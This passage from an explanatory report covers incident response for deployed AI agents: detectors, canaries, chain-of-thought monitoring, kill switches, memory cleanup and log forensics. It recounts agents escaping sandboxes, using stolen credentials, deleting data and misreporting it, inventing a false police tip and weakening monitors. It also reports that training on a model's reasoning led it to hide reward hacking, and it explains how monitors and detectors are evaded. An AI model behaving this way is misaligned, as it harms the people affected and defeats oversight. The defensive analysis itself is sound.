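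Nasr and colleagues beat MELON in 76% of cases without using knowledge of how it worked, and in 95% when they simulated an attacker who knew the design. MELON can also miss attacks that weren't designed to evade it. If a forged invoice changes only the account number, the payment still comes from the clerk's request, so it doesn't appear in the second run. The agent's search for a password also arose from the clerk's task, so MELON would probably allow it.

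A team can also compare an agent with its own past behaviour, by recording what it normally does over some weeks and looking for departures from that baseline. This is harder than for ordinary software because an agent's execution is non-deterministic, and an alert on every unfamiliar sequence of actions would go off constantly. Broader measures vary less, such as which systems the agent contacts, how many records it reads and whom it writes to. A change of model can shift all of these at once, and the team then has to build a new baseline. A fault present from the start is part of the baseline and raises no alert.

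David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early because an attacker will probably have to refine it over several attempts. An agent looking for a way round an obstacle may also produce failed calls.

If an agent is normally refused permission five times a day, and the refusals are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution and would reach 15 or more by chance about once in twelve years. Real refusals tend to come in groups, however. One expired password can cause dozens in a morning, so the first step after a high count is to check for a routine cause.

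### Decoys

A canary is a file, password or record that has no legitimate use. The company puts it where an intruder or a straying agent might find it and sets an alarm on it. For the invoice agent, this could be a file in the shared folder that appears to contain an administrator's password. The password doesn't work, but any attempt to log in with it alerts the security team.

Canaries, such as a decoy file containing a false password, can have a very low false alarm rate, which matters more than catching every attack. If an organisation has a million honest agent sessions and ten attacks a month, and the canaries are touched by one honest session and catch only three of the attacks, the team gets three true alarms and one false one each month. Keeping the rate that low takes some care, because backup programs open every file and an assistant that indexes a company's documents will read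 the decoy too. An attempted login with the false password is therefore a stronger sign of an attack than opening the file.

The three US agencies suggest using canaries to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds, according to The Vanguard USA. They have in mind agents that move through a network and use stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did in July. An agent that stays within its bounds will never touch a canary, so canaries would not detect one that pays a forged invoice through the normal payment tool.

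The evidence for canaries in this role is thin. Tracebit, which sells them, reports that its canaries detected outside testers in both exercises attacking Riot Games, a video game company. With only two attempts, the true detection rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. The testers were also acting as intruders, so the exercises did not test whether canaries catch an agent that strays from its task during its own work.

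A capable model may also recognise a canary as a decoy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is much more likely than its predecessors to notice that it is in a test, according to thezvi. A password file in an odd place could make a model suspect a test. A team can make this less likely by giving its canaries ordinary names and putting them among real files.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. A person or a second model can read it and stop a run before any harm occurs. This is the only one of the five methods that can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, and it also works when no attacker is involved. A monitor that paused Claude Mythos 5 at the words "NOT okay", before the model published its package, would have given someone time to review the run.

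Google uses separate monitors for its models' reasoning and their actions, and a dedicated team responds to what the monitors flag. According to thezvi, the company calls the monitoring of reasoning one of its most effective techniques. It avoids using the monitors' verdicts in training, because a model could learn to write reasoning that passes the monitor without changing its behaviour.

Google estimated the size of this effect by analysing an existing small training run in which the training acted directly on the written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Here, a shortcut means a case of reward hacking.

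| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A team that counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

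This was one small run, and shortcuts in training tasks are different from theft or sabotage. Nearly two thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end of the run, so monitoring lost much of its value but kept some. For a company that trains its own version of a model, the practical lesson is not to reward or penalise the written reasoning. A company that buys a model can ask whether the vendor follows the same practice.

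Models may also differ in how far they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this than any current model, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the test didn't yet exist. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. If that holds generally, reading the reasoning should work best on long, difficult tasks, such as breaking out of a sandbox. But paying the wrong account takes little thought, and the reasoning might contain nothing unusual.

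When the monitor is a language model, hostile text that the agent copies into its reasoning can steer the monitor too. According to National Law Review, the US agencies advise operators to treat the outputs they monitor as possible attacks on the monitor, keep the monitoring processes and logs out of the agent's reach, and test the monitors by having people attack them.

An agent's reasoning is more useful as grounds for investigation than as proof of what happened, as Anthropic found when it withdrew its first judgement of its incidents.

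### Records that the agent doesn't write

A company that runs its own agent can collect the model's text and every tool call. If a vendor runs the agent, that record is on the vendor's servers, and the customer may see little of it. As TechRadar points out, the customer still has the logs of the systems the agent acts on. The identity provider, the service that checks logins and issues access tokens, records when the agent signed in and with what permissions. The mail server records each message, and the cloud platform records each file opened or deleted.

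Another advantage of these logs is that the agent doesn't write them. A database log that the Replit agent had no permission to alter would have shown its deletion, whatever the agent reported. Hugging Face's report to the police in July shows that the target of an agent's attack can detect it without help from the agent's operator.

The Mitiga co-founder's TechRadar article criticises the US practices for leaving identity out of monitoring. The monitoring practice lists four layers: the model, the harness (the software around the model), the host machine and the network. By identity, the article means the accounts, tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts, such as a token that lets a program call another service, or a grant by which an employee allows an application to read a mailbox.

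The criticism carries more weight for customers than for developers, who control the harness and can record every tool call at its source. A company that rents an agent controls neither the model nor the harness, so the missing layer may be the best one available to it. The US practices do cover identity elsewhere, by calling for each agent's access to be limited to what its tasks require and for credentials to be revoked after an incident. The critic co-founded a security firm and has an interest in the subject, but others share the concern. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon's cloud division that helps customers with incidents, told NIST's May workshop that organisations should catalogue each AI system's roles, keys, service accounts and tokens before anything goes wrong.

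The monitoring only works with such a catalogue. If the invoice agent signs in with the clerk's account, the log shows only the clerk, and an unusual payment at three in the morning looks like an employee working late. A separate account gives the agent its own history, so the team can set an alert for the first time it signs in to the purchasing system.

Identity logs record what an account did but not why. Participants at the NIST workshop therefore recommended also collecting records of the model's reasoning, according to ExecutiveGov. If a vendor holds the reasoning, the customer's contract has to provide for access to those records.

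### Existing tools or a separate console

Most large security teams already send their logs to one system, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which searches them and raises alerts. A company that adopts agents can send the agents' records to that system or buy a separate console built for agents.

Staff already watch the existing monitoring system, including at night. It also holds other records that help explain an agent's behaviour. A strange tool call is much more alarming next to a login from a new country or a change to the supplier register, and an analyst can connect these only if the records are in one place. A second console needs its own staff, or people will open it only after the damage is done.

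The case for a separate console is that SIEM systems suit short, regular entries, while a trajectory is a long text that somebody has to read in order. A million sessions a month at 200 kilobytes each would produce 200 gigabytes, which is expensive in systems that charge by volume. Trajectories also contain whatever the agent read, including customers' letters and staff records, so fewer people should have access to them than to login data.

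Splitting the logs avoids most of these problems. The SIEM receives a short entry for each tool call with the agent's identity, session number, action, and any verdict from a detector or monitor. At ten calls a session and one kilobyte per entry, that is about 10 gigabytes a month. The full trajectories stay in a restricted store, where analysts can look them up by session number. Alerts for consequential actions and canaries can go straight to the staff on duty. Weaker signals, such as a classifier's score, can wait until something else draws attention to the session.

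There is no settled standard for any of this yet. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring AI after deployment, according to *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). MeriTalk reports that NIST may extend SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs, to cover records from AI models, and plans separate work on tracing what AI systems do. Until there is a standard, the fields in each log entry will differ between vendors, and a company with agents from three vendors may have to translate three formats.

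A company can test its detection and response without waiting for a standard. Once a month, someone outside the security team can send the agent that processes invoices a forged bill directing payment to an account the company owns, and have the agent's test account try a canary password, a decoy that triggers an alert when used. The company then measures how long it takes a person on duty to open the alert. If that takes four hours and the bank sends payments within minutes, payments have to be held until they have been checked.

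## Stopping an agent and removing what it left behind

Suppose an alert shows that an invoice agent has started paying a stranger. A handler who follows the SQL injection playbook disconnects the server the agent runs on, and the agent stops. But six payments the agent scheduled for that evening are still in the payment system, and its access token still works from any other computer. A second agent, in the purchasing department, reads the same saved notes as the first. The model runs on the vendor's machines, which the handler can't access.

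### Why permissions matter more than machines

An agent can affect only the systems that its accounts, tokens and keys give it access to, wherever its program runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* illustrates this with a hidden rule that has reached many agents in one organisation and tells them to delete everything they can. An agent with administrator rights over cloud storage can delete the company's files, and also the backups if the same account controls them. An agent that can only draft text can't delete anything, but it still needs attention because it can pass the rule on to an agent with more permissions.

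In ShadowLeak, the attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, OpenAI's servers sent the Gmail data to the attacker's address, so the request might not have appeared in the employee's browser or the company's security logs. Withdrawing ChatGPT's access to the mailbox would have stopped the attack, but disconnecting the employee's laptop would not have.

Locking the agent's own account may not be enough either. If the agent has found a manager's password in a shared folder, it can log in as the manager. The safest rule is to treat every password, key and token in the agent's trajectory as exposed and replace it.

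### Containment in five steps

The handlers have to revoke the agent's permissions and stop the actions it has already started. Each step has some downside for the business, and some steps destroy evidence unless somebody copies it first. For the invoice agent, the steps would look like this.

| Step | What it stops | What it breaks | What to copy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the run | Further tool calls by this agent | Invoices in progress, some of them half processed | The context and the tool results so far |
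| Revoke tokens and grants | Use of mail, files and payments from any machine | Every person or program that shares the account | The list of tokens and grants, with their dates and issuers |
| Block outgoing traffic | Leaks and contact with outside systems | Ordinary email, and the link to a hosted model | Connection records that the firewall soon overwrites |
| Freeze queued actions | Payments, messages and jobs that are waiting to run | Payments to honest suppliers | The queue in its current order |
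| Pause similar agents | The same cause acting elsewhere | Work in every department that uses them | Each agent's memory and configuration |

The order should change when copying would delay a step that prevents further losses. For example, if the bank collects payments every ten minutes, the handlers should freeze the payment queue first. Where possible, they should suspend the agent's program instead of closing it, so that the context stays intact and somebody can copy it later.

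*Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends similar steps, along with making shared storage read-only and switching off automatic forwarding and synchronisation between agents. All these measures work even when nobody yet knows which text caused the behaviour or where it is stored. This is an advantage over SQL injection, where handlers have to find the attacker's address before they can block it.

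### Halting the run

Telling the agent to stop is the weakest way to halt it, because the instruction is just more text in its context. The halt should come from software that the agent can't influence.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that the company introduced in November 2026 to track all the research jobs that use its models. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job receives an identification number when it starts. When the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that number. To stop the job, a monitor marks the number as terminated, and the software refuses the job's later requests. This check runs outside the job's own code, so a faulty job can't ignore the order. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary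 store of recent authorisations that helps the system handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

An incident in September shows why OpenAI wanted this. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, an internal research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in its sandbox. A monitor caught it and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should stop. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. An agent making one tool call every five seconds could make 1,800 calls in that time, compared with seven in 35 seconds.

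The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. If an alert sits unopened for four hours, stopping the job faster barely shortens the total delay. The September delay was mostly a problem of authority, which a company can fix with little effort by writing down who may stop which agent without asking for approval.

Control Room also stops only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process around the model may continue after it loses authorisation. If the model has already written and started a script that copies files, the script can keep running. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

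Control Room covers OpenAI's research. OpenAI has separate shutdown tools for the models it serves to customers. A company that rents an agent can get a similar effect by routing all the agent's model requests through a gateway, a program the company controls that can refuse them. The company then has to choose what happens when the gateway fails. Refusing all requests is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, since most suppliers can wait a few hours, but it would be a harder choice for an agent that answers emergency calls.

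Halting an agent can also leave a task half done. The agent may have paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, and if restarted, it could pay again. The handlers therefore need the payment system's list of completed payments, not the agent's notes.

### Revoking access and blocking traffic

An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. Changing the password often leaves existing tokens valid. Some services check only a token's digital signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so a revoked token can work until it expires. A company can limit this gap by issuing its agents tokens that last only fifteen minutes. If a token lasts a month, the handlers have to rely on each service's own way of blocking it.

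Revoking access affects only the agent if the company gave it its own account, but if the agent signs in as the clerk, revocation locks out the clerk too, so handlers may hesitate. Handlers can easily miss grants that employees made themselves, such as permission for an assistant to read a calendar, because these are attached to the employees' accounts.

Blocking outgoing traffic is a useful second barrier, though data can still leave through an approved site, as it did in EchoLeak. A strict block also cuts an agent off from a model hosted elsewhere, so there is no point in keeping the agent running to observe it. Handlers who want to keep observing the agent would have to allow traffic only to the model's address.

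### Pausing agents that share the cause

Two agents can fail in the same way because they share a memory, a document store, a set of instructions or a model. They can also compromise one another by exchanging messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis* borrows a method from epidemiology to estimate whether such a problem will spread. The average number of agents that one compromised agent goes on to compromise is roughly:

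contacts per day × days active × chance of delivery × chance that the text works × chance that it persists

If this number is above one, the compromise keeps spreading. Checking each type of agent separately can hide this. Suppose a compromised mail agent compromises, on average, 0.6 other mail agents and 0.5 payment agents, and a compromised payment agent compromises 0.6 other payment agents and 0.5 mail agents. The compromise would die out within either group alone, but it spreads across the two because each compromised agent compromises 1.1 others in total. In the paper's own example, which uses invented values, the combined number is 1.092, and isolating the agents and protecting their saved state reduces it to 0.381.

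If handlers halve the time that a compromised agent stays active, the 1.1 in the formula falls to 0.55. One compromised agent then leads to 1 / (1 − 0.55), or about 2.2, compromised agents in total, including the first. The calculation assumes that agents act independently and that plenty of uncompromised agents remain, which is rarely true within one company. It still gives handlers a reason to cut messages between different kinds of agents early, even if each kind seems safe on its own.

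### Payments, emails and other actions that are hard to undo

Freezing the queue helps only with actions that haven't happened yet. A company can reverse a deletion if it has a backup that the agent couldn't touch. A payment is harder to reverse, because the bank can ask for the money back but the thief may have already withdrawn it. A company may be able to recall an email sent to a colleague within its own mail system, but not one sent to an outsider. It can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't undo a leak of customers' names and illnesses.

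For actions that are hard to undo, the practical substitute is delay. Suppose the time it takes the company to notice a bad payment follows an exponential distribution with an average of four hours, and the company notices a share q of bad payments at all. If the payment system holds each payment for h hours, the chance of stopping a bad one is:

q × (1 − e^(−h/4))

If the company eventually notices every bad payment, holding payments for four hours stops 63% of the bad ones, eight hours stops 86% and a day stops 99.8%. If it notices only half, even a week's hold can't stop more than half. Holding payments for a day does little harm when suppliers expect their money within a month. A day's delay on every email would make a customer service agent useless, so a company might hold only messages that carry attachments to new addresses.

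Limits in ordinary code can also make an irreversible action reversible. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends refusing bulk deletions, keeping older versions of files in a form nobody can alter, using separate accounts for backups and storing at least one copy offline. It also warns that an agent with control over backup settings could damage the means of recovery, for example by making backups expire sooner.

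### Removing the cause when there is no patch

The cause of an agent incident can be a sentence that the software keeps putting back into the context, so there may be no faulty query to correct. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists the places where such a cause can survive and recommends rebuilding each one from a copy that the agent could never write to.

| Store | How it can hold the cause | How to rebuild it |
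|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and startup files | Somebody, or the agent itself, has added a line | Restore the approved text from a protected archive |
| Memory, summaries and saved procedures | The agent has saved hostile text, perhaps in its own words | Rebuild from records that show where each note came from |
| Document index | The search system still holds a copy of a deleted document | Remove the document, then build the index again |
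| Skills and plugins (packaged instructions or code for a type of task) | A package contains a hidden instruction or program | Reinstall a known version and check its digital fingerprint |
| Tool definitions | The supplier changed the description after approval | Restore the approved description and require new approval for changes |
| Configuration and hooks (commands that run automatically) | A command runs whenever a session starts | List every automatic command and restore a clean file |
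| Model and adapters (small add-on files that alter a model) | Training has taught the model to misbehave on a signal | Return to a version from a trusted source |

Replacing the model is quick, but it deals only with the last row, because the new model receives the same instructions, notes and documents. It may be better at ignoring a planted command, but a saved note such as "this supplier's account number has changed" contains no command, and even a perfectly obedient and careful model would have little reason to doubt it.

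If the cause is instead in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, clearing the memory does nothing. Ordinary further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor in the weights, though a specialised method did better in tests. Microsoft has built a scanner that flagged 36 of 41 deliberately poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, but it looks mainly for fixed trigger phrases and doesn't examine memory or configuration. *Compositional Threat Analysis*, which reviewed evidence up to August 2026, found no confirmed case of a backdoor in a released model's weights. Unless the company uses an adapter from an unknown publisher, its handlers can reasonably check the weights last.

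Memory is the hardest store to clean. Searching for the original hostile sentence can miss copies that the agent has rewritten during later tasks. Restoring a backup fails if the text arrived before the backup was made, and a dormant note may be months old. If the software recorded the origin of each note, the handlers can delete everything that came from outsiders, or that the agent derived from it, and keep the preferences that the clerk typed. Without such records, they have to either read every note or erase the whole memory, which may discard months of useful corrections.

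The handlers should also clean all connected agents before letting any of them synchronise. Otherwise a cleaned agent can receive the hostile note again from one they haven't cleaned yet.

After an uninstructed action there may be no poisoned store. If the invoice agent used the manager's password because it had no purchase order and no permitted way to finish, the cause is a combination of the model, the task and the available password. The remedy is to remove the password from the shared folder, block the agent from creating purchase orders, and give it an easy way to hand the invoice to a person. The handoff deserves as much care as the restrictions, because OpenAI listed the lack of a safe way to stop among the causes of the Hugging Face attack.

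### Leftovers outside the agent

Some of what an agent creates stays on other systems after the agent is stopped. The invoice agent might have added an account to the supplier register, set up a rule that forwards the clerk's mail, or scheduled a program to run each night. None of these disappears when the handlers rebuild the agent's memory.

In May 2026, ordinary malware called Mini Shai-Hulud infected about 323 packages on npm, a public store of JavaScript code. It added commands to the settings of a coding agent and a code editor, so that it ran again when a programmer started an agent session or opened a folder in the editor. Each time, it collected passwords and looked for other projects to copy itself into. Deleting the infected package or the agent's conversation history would have left those commands in place.

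In the second case, OpenAI's agents obtained limited permission to change source code during the attack on Hugging Face. They then tried to start Hugging Face's automated build system, which turns code into finished software, but the company's controls blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, other companies could have installed altered software long after OpenAI had shut down the agents.

Handlers can search for leftovers by starting from the agent's permissions. For each permission, they work out what it could be used to create, then look for everything the agent's identity has created since the incident began. An agent with access to a code repository could have created new keys or automated jobs, and one with access to a mailbox could have created forwarding rules. The search has to cover every identity the agent used, including the manager's.

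Deleting what an agent left on the original system may not complete the cleanup. After PyPI removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, for example, only the owners of the 15 systems that had installed it could clean them.

### Deciding when to restart

Before putting the agent back into service, the team replays the incident against the new controls, using the saved context and a simulated payment system. A control in ordinary code needs only a few tests, but a change to the instructions or the model needs many runs with varied wording. The replay should also start with the rebuilt memory, because a test with an empty memory would miss a note that survived the clean-up.

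*Compositional Threat Analysis* advises replacing credentials, checking the rules that limit the agent's tools and running tests with decoys before restoring network and messaging access in stages. The invoice agent could first read invoices and draft payments for a clerk to approve. It might then make up to 20 payments a day to registered suppliers, of at most $500 each, with the clerk checking them daily. If every payment went wrong, the company would lose at most $10,000 before the clerk's next check. This maximum holds however the model behaves, provided ordinary code enforces the limits, so the company doesn't have to rely on its estimate of the failure rate.

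Nobody can show that the cause is gone for good, so someone has to accept the remaining risk. The written decision should record the person responsible for the business process, the model version, the number of test runs and failures, and the largest loss that the limits allow. It should lapse when the vendor changes the model or the company adds a tool, because the test results then no longer apply to the agent in use.

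AI developers are moving towards similar rules for their own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an aspiration. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before each advance: research in a sandbox, use by its own staff, and release to the public. An invoice agent doesn't need a document on that scale, but its operator should also require more evidence before giving it more access.

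### Building the response into the agent

People can rarely act within seconds, so some researchers want the agent to handle incidents itself. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, present what they describe as the first incident response framework for agents built on language models. A developer writes short rules that specify when to check for an incident, what to check for and how the agent should respond. For example, under one rule, the agent might check after running Python code whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, and if so, delete the copy and look for others.

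After each tool call, AIR selects the rules for that tool. The agent then inspects its surroundings and judges, in ordinary language, whether the incident a rule describes has happened. If so, it carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the original task. The model then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future, and AIR treats this step as eradication.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three agents. One wrote and ran code, another did household tasks in a simulation, and the third operated a web browser. The researchers gave the agents risky tasks and judged the results by hand.

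| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Future repeat blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that they counted as repairable | 535 |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The code agent's repair figure shows that repair can do little in some kinds of work. Xiao and colleagues marked 18 of the 25 types of coding incident as irreversible, and these made up 445 of the 567 incidents. Posting a sensitive file online fits that label, but some of the other types, such as writing a buggy search pattern, look easy to correct, so the true share is probably lower.

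The browser agent's success rate was 98% with written remedies and 77% when it had to work out its own repair. The new blocking rules reduced incidents on 100 coding tasks from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. Each round used the same tasks, however, and no attacker was rewording requests to get round the rules. The rules depend on a model's reading of a plan, so they resemble a detector more than a patch.

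AIR took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident and 11 to 26 seconds to respond. Writing the new rule took 36 to 94 seconds. The checks made harmless household and browser tasks take 40% to 44% longer. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be about 3.5%. A company with a million sessions a month would need a much larger test, since each false alarm ends a task.

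AIR relies on the agent's judgement and permissions. An agent steered by hostile text may judge that nothing is wrong, and revoking its access would take away the tools it uses to make repairs. AIR can also destroy evidence, because its example rule for a phishing email has the agent delete the message, which a handler would want to keep. AIR therefore suits small accidents within a single run, such as an exposed copy of a file, better than a suspected attack.

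### Asking another model to respond

A separate model could investigate in the agent's place, with its own account and no shared memory. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this for ordinary servers. The researchers attacked ten cloud machines over real network connections, saved a read-only copy of each disk, and gave the copies to 23 models along with a security product's alerts. Only 30% to 40% of the attackers' actions set off alerts, and the rest changed the disk without triggering any.

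Each model had to report what had happened and write a clean-up plan. Three of the tested models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) also graded the results against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. None gave noticeably higher scores to its own developer's models, and on a sample, their scores closely matched a human expert's. On average, the models scored about 68% for finding problems and 47% for planning the clean-up. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79% and 66%, while GPT-5.5 scored 71% and 36%. No model found and fixed everything on any machine.

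The plans usually began correctly, for instance by stopping a malicious program, but many left out changing the stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection or checking that the business service still worked. The models were also worse at finding the mechanisms that restart an attack after a clean-up (59% on average) than at finding malicious files and processes (75%). This matters for agents because they often leave behind such mechanisms, including startup commands and scheduled jobs.

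Wang and colleagues gave the models a general written routine for investigation, with no details of the individual machines. Claude Opus 4.7's score for planning the removal of these restart mechanisms rose from 49% to 75%, and GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%. But the routine sometimes lowered scores. GLM-5.1 scored 12 points lower at finding problems on one machine, perhaps because it stopped looking once it reached the end of the routine.

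The models only wrote reports, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they carried out their plans. The compromised machines were ordinary servers without poisoned memories or tool descriptions, and the models are several releases behind today's best. For now, the results support using a model to search disks and draft a plan, and having a person check the draft against a list of steps that models tend to omit. Giving the model permission to act makes more sense for steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing an agent, than for deleting files.

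Even a good model may refuse to help when a team needs it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at the case involving a self-spreading malicious package, apparently for safety reasons, and produced no report.

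## Reconstructing what an agent did and telling those affected

When an AI agent causes harm, several companies may hold parts of the evidence, and some of it may expire before anyone looks for it. Handlers who follow the SQL injection playbook, by contrast, find their evidence in log files on their own server. The company handling the agent incident still has to tell its bank, its customers and sometimes a regulator what happened, often within days.

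### The records an investigator needs

CoSAI recommends that AI systems log their inputs, outputs, model version, retrieved documents and tool calls, along with the identity behind each action and a session number that links the entries. If the invoice agent has paid a stranger, investigators can use each record to help answer a different question about the payment.

| Record | What handlers can learn from it |
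|---|---|
| Standing instructions and settings | Which limits the company had set, and whether anyone had changed them |
| Model version | Whether the vendor has replaced the model since the incident |
| Full inputs, including retrieved documents | Whether an invoice, web page or tool description contained steering text |
| Memory at the time | Whether a note from an earlier session influenced the payment |
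| Raw outputs, including written reasoning | What the model produced before other software filtered or shortened it |
| Tool calls, including refused ones | What the agent did, what it tried to do and which limits held |
| Permissions in force | What else the agent could have reached |
| Session number and times | Which entries in other systems' logs belong to this run |

Investigators need a copy of what the agent read, not just a list of files, because someone may edit or delete a file afterwards. According to Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* (2026), the web page Anthropic's model had read contained no description of a suspect, so Anthropic concluded that the model had invented the one in its false police tip. An outsider could check this conclusion only against the page as it stood when the model read it.

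Refused calls are easy to leave out of a log because they change nothing, but they can show where a run went wrong. If the purchasing system refused the agent's requests three times before the agent went looking for a manager's password, a log of only successful calls would omit those refusals and show an ordinary login by the manager.

An agent's outputs need to be saved because a rerun may produce different ones. If the agent pays the right supplier on the rerun, incident handlers may conclude that the finance team made the mistake. CoSAI gives the same reason for preserving raw outputs. Outputs should be logged before any filtering, because removing a suspicious link from an answer also removes the evidence of a leak.

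Handlers can also use the saved outputs to replay the incident exactly, without running the model. On a test system, they feed the recorded outputs and tool results to the harness, the software around the model. The harness then makes the same calls in the same order, and the handlers can see which rule let the payment through. To find out how likely the failure is to happen again, they still have to run the model many times.

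### What the agent writes and what other systems record

If a handler asks an agent why it paid the stranger, the agent will usually give an explanation. The model writes that explanation from whatever is in its context and can't look up the calculation that led to the payment. If the context is gone, the model has only the question to work from. If the hostile text is still there, it can shape the explanation. The EchoLeak email, for example, included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it. Replit's agent wrongly reported that the deleted data couldn't be recovered. TechRadar therefore recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim. Reasoning the model wrote during the run is better evidence, but Anthropic had to withdraw a judgement that relied on it too heavily.

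The harness log is more reliable because ordinary code writes an entry each time it forwards a call. The log records what the agent requested, which can differ from what happened. If a payment request times out, the log may not show whether the bank made the payment. If the agent runs a script that opens 10,000 files, the log may contain only one entry.

The third kind of evidence is the log of the system the agent acted on. Philadelphia's police learned of the false tip from Anthropic and then found it in their website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Those records showed that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's logs could show that the model had sent the form, but not whether a detective had read it.

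The receiving system's log is less useful for establishing who acted and why. The model that sent the police a tip had left the name and contact fields blank, so they had no obvious way to trace it to Anthropic. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model queried a crime mapping tool in Australia with credentials that the tool supplies to visitors' browsers. In the owner's log, such requests could look like those of any member of the public.

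Handlers learn most by comparing the harness log with the receiving system's log. For example, a payment in a bank's log with no matching call in the harness log suggests that the agent had another route, such as a script or a stolen password, or that somebody else used its account. A call with no matching payment suggests that the request failed or that the bank's log is incomplete. The comparison only works if the two logs' clocks agree. Published accounts date OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government site to either 18 or 19 June because they use different time zones.

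### Protecting the log from the agent

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the best evidence of what it did. The first protection is to write the log through an account the agent can't use, on a machine it can't reach. Agents have weakened their own monitors before, according to Mitiga's co-founder in TechRadar.

A second protection makes changes visible. The logging software computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

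hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint before it, the double bar joins the two, and H is a hash function. Altering entry 50 changes fingerprint 50 and every later one, so recalculating the fingerprints exposes the edit. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate system. If it does this every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most about the last minute of the log without detection.

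The chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. It can't show that the harness recorded every call or that the entries were accurate.

### When the logs expire before the warning

All these methods require logs that still exist. A TechRadar article gives 90 days as the typical log retention period and cites three cases from 2026 in which the delays approached or exceeded that limit. The article gives no source for this figure, and retention varies between products, but the comparison is easy to check against the dates. The fourth row below is another of Anthropic's incidents.

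| Incident in 2026 | Date | Developer learned of it | Affected party learned of it | A 90-day log would lose the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 16 October |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 17 September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | Late July or later | By 29 August |
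| Third-party systems (early Claude Opus 4.6) | January | August | August or later | By 1 May |

The 72 days in the Philadelphia case ended when Anthropic found the tip. The police heard nine days later, on day 81, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the Australian government's figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. With both dates in Australian time, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by day 54, so more than a third of the delay came after the company knew about it. OpenAI has apologised and accepts that it should have responded better.

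Google's four months run from May to 18 September, when it publicly confirmed the breaches after a newspaper report. The testing firm Irregular had told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google told the three companies but did not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies still had their logs by then. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the breaches required public disclosure.

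The Anthropic incident from January was the hardest to catch. The company found it in August, after widening its search to about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. The owners of the affected systems would have needed at least six months of logs to check Anthropic's account.

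### Five days in an Australian inbox

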